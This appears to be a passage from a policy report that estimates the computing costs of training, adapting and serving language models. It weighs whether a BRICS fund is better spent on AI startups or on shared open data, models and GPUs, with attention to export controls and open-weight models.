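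What those hours can achieve depends on the job. The developers of leading models seldom publish how much computing they use, so suppose that training one takes 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, roughly what outside researchers estimated for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion of these calculations a second. If the developer achieves 40% of that speed, the run takes:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 350 million GPU hours

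That would cost about $960 million. The estimate is rough, and the best models of late 2026 may cost more to train, but it fits a forecast cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) that training costs would reach $1 billion by 2027.

Published figures for two older models are more certain. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours for V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek counted only the final training run, not earlier experiments or salaries. When V3 came out in December 2024, it was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*.

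Adapting an existing model is much cheaper. For example, a company could use eight H100s for 20 days to further train an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters on its own text. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). If the company achieves 20% of the chips' top speed, it can process about 15 billion tokens, which is probably far more good Amharic text than it could find.

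The company then offers the model to 100,000 users, who each ask two questions a day. Each question is 1,000 tokens long, including instructions and background documents, and each answer is 300 tokens. Eight H100s should handle this, with spare capacity for busy hours.

It could instead pay to use Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much stronger Chinese open-weight model, on its developer's servers. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which comes to half a cent per question, or $1,000 a day.

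| Job | GPU hours | Cost | What $1 million pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a leading model | 350 million | $960 million | 0.1% of the run |
| Repeat Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | $85 million | 1.2% of the run |
| Repeat DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | $7.6 million | 13% of the run |
| Adapt a 30-billion-parameter model | 3,840 | $10,500 | 95 runs |
| Serve 100,000 users with that model for a year | 70,080 | $192,000 | About five years |
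| Serve them with Kimi K3.1 Pro for a year | Paid by token | $365,000 | 2.7 years |

A startup fund of any plausible size could not pay for a leading model, but it could easily pay for adapting and running smaller ones. Many companies doing this work would spend more on engineers than on computing. Ten engineers on $30,000 a year cost $300,000, compared with $192,000 for eight H100s.

The estimate for Kimi is the easiest to get wrong. Models like this often reason at length before they answer, and providers usually charge for the reasoning as output. If Kimi generated 3,000 extra tokens for each question, the annual bill would rise to about $2.6 million, and $1 million would last less than five months. A founder should measure token use on a few hundred real questions before setting prices.

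GPU prices also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At those prices, $1 million bought about 588,000 hours in October and 426,000 in March. Customers without contracts could hardly find GPUs at any price. The managers of a fund that pays out over five years should expect such swings.

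Newer chips are not always better value. Nvidia's B200 does a little over twice as many training calculations per hour as the H100, but renting one cost $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is about three and a half times the October rental price of an H100, although H100 prices had also begun to rise.

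### What money alone does not buy

Since 2022, American export rules have limited sales of top-end AI chips to China and several other countries, as Tavenner (2026) explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Russia and Iran face even broader bans on American technology. If a fund gave a company in Tehran $1 million, it would still be illegal for an American cloud provider to serve that company. The UAE has needed American licences to buy advanced chips, and has received some. For most companies in Brazil, India or Ethiopia that want to rent a few GPUs, price is a bigger obstacle than these controls.

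Chinese companies have the money to buy many more chips than they can get. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory chips. China's government also holds back imports. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale deliveries. Some Chinese companies get around the shortage by renting computing abroad. While the shortage lasts, China will probably have little computing to give to other BRICS members, although it may still offer some for diplomatic reasons.

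OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, Russia or Iran. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it does not serve, such as China. A small stake from a BRICS fund with some Chinese money would not break that limit, but a founder would need to track who owned the rest of her company.

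A startup can avoid unreliable local power by renting GPUs in another country, but its customers still need charged phones and an internet connection. Only 27% of people in low-income countries, which include Ethiopia, use the internet, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. *Beyond Automation* (2025) describes a similar problem in India, where free trials of ChatGPT and Gemini subscriptions did little for people with poor broadband or old devices. A venture fund can't fix this, because networks and power lines cost far more than a startup and take years to build.

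Governments that want to train models at home have to deal directly with the power supply. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) considers whether Brazil and Mexico could run older GPUs for longer periods instead of using the newest chips. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, so this makes sense mainly where power is cheap and the alternative is no chips at all.

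A startup can use its funding to hire experienced engineers from other companies, but if every startup in Addis Ababa does this, salaries rise and the number of engineers stays the same. Many engineers can also work remotely for foreign employers that pay more. Training new ones takes years, so a fund seeking quick results will tend to favour Bengaluru or São Paulo, where engineers are easier to find.

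Some local data are cheap to collect. Suppose each hour of recorded Amharic speech takes five hours of work to record, transcribe and check, at $4 an hour. A thousand hours would cost $20,000, and should be enough to adapt an existing multilingual speech model. Medical records are much harder to get, because a hospital has to protect its patients' privacy and may refuse at any price. Farm data fall in between, because a company can pay for photographs of diseased leaves but may have to wait for the right season to take them.

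### How open-weight models change the calculation

Open-weight models let a company skip the $960 million step, and most of the best ones are Chinese. The best open-weight models are also close to the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The paper measures the lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

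Other measures show a larger gap. Epoch AI's own index shows an average gap of four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to new tasks. For a crop adviser or a clinic's appointment system, even a ten-month delay is a small disadvantage, because last winter's best model would usually be good enough. The delay matters more to a company that sells software for finding security flaws, because its rivals will use the newest models.

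These general scores don't measure how well a model handles Amharic, so an Ethiopian company has to run its own tests. A model that comes first in English and Chinese may still do worse in a smaller language than an older competitor with better training data.

The largest open-weight models are expensive to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). If each parameter takes half a byte, the model alone fills 1.5 terabytes, more than 18 H100s can hold. In practice, a company would rent three machines with eight H100s each, for about $576,000 a year. Moonshot's own service would be cheaper for the 100,000 users in the example, unless the model reasoned at length. Willison notes that Moonshot charges the same price as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model. Savings come mostly from using smaller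 models, or from providers that compete to host the same model.

That competition is possible because anyone with enough GPUs can host the model. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers in July 2026, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, the previous version, because it had run out of computing capacity. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could serve the customers it couldn't. A Brazilian or Indian provider can also host the model and keep its users' data in the country.

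Moonshot also cannot take back a model that others have downloaded, so a downloaded model is safer to depend on than a subscription. The company could still stop publishing new versions, and users would fall behind within a year or so. Chinese models tend to avoid or slant some political subjects, which is a serious defect in a news service but hardly matters in software that reads X-rays.

### Paying for companies or for shared resources

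Supporters of startup capital can point to Stanford HAI, which reports that use of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rises strongly with a country's income per person even though most of the tools cost little or nothing. A free English chatbot may be of no use to a farmer who speaks only Oromo. A local company can add speech in her language, connect the chatbot to market prices and send someone to her village to show how it works. That work needs funding, which banks seldom provide.

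The worked example supports this argument, since its ten engineers cost more than the eight GPUs they need. According to the OECD, the first investments in an AI startup pay for a prototype, model development and a market test, and the next pay for product development and gaining customers. Free computing covers only part of this. India's experience also supports the argument, because many of its subsidised GPUs have stood idle.

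Still, investors may choose the wrong companies for this purpose. Deals of more than $100 million made up 73% of venture investment in AI in 2025, according to the OECD, and software for Oromo-speaking farmers is unlikely to attract one that large. The income pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people in poorer countries are less likely to have the good phone and connection they need before any application can help them.

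The argument for funding shared resources is that data and models cost little to copy. When a fund puts $500,000 into one company, that company normally keeps its data and model private. If the same money pays for open speech data and models, every company, university and ministry in the country can use them. Ethiopia similarly built its digital identity system on free shared software.

Shared computing has a similar advantage. A joint buyer with a large order might pay about the $2.74 transaction price, while a small company that accepts the median advertised price pays 29% more. The $1 million in the example would cover one adaptation run for each of 95 teams, or two equity investments of $500,000. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) notes that the largest private clusters are far bigger than most national supercomputers. A BRICS pool would be tiny beside those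 clusters, but adapting models does not require a huge cluster.

Shared computing can also go to waste, as in India, if officials offer the wrong chips or make the application process too slow. More computing does not guarantee better work either, as *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found for papers at leading language technology conferences. Open models carry a different risk, because a developer cannot recall one that criminals have downloaded, though a model such as an Amharic speech recogniser is unlikely to help them much. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting models could increase this risk by pushing users to find ways around the rules, and proposes hardware safeguards instead. These may work for large data centres but would do little about small models on laptops.

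No study appears to have directly compared startup investment with shared computing or open models. For a neglected language, the available evidence favours spending first on open data and models, because one payment serves many users and private investors have little reason to make it. Once those resources exist, the evidence favours investing in companies, which still need money for salaries, sales and support.

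A BRICS fund could both invest in AI companies and pay for open models. Suppose an open speech model costs $50,000 per language: $20,000 for recordings, $10,500 for computing and the rest for an engineer and testers. Twenty languages would cost $1 million. A fund that had planned to invest $8 million equally in 16 AI companies would have to give up two of them to cover that cost, and the other 14 could use the models for free.
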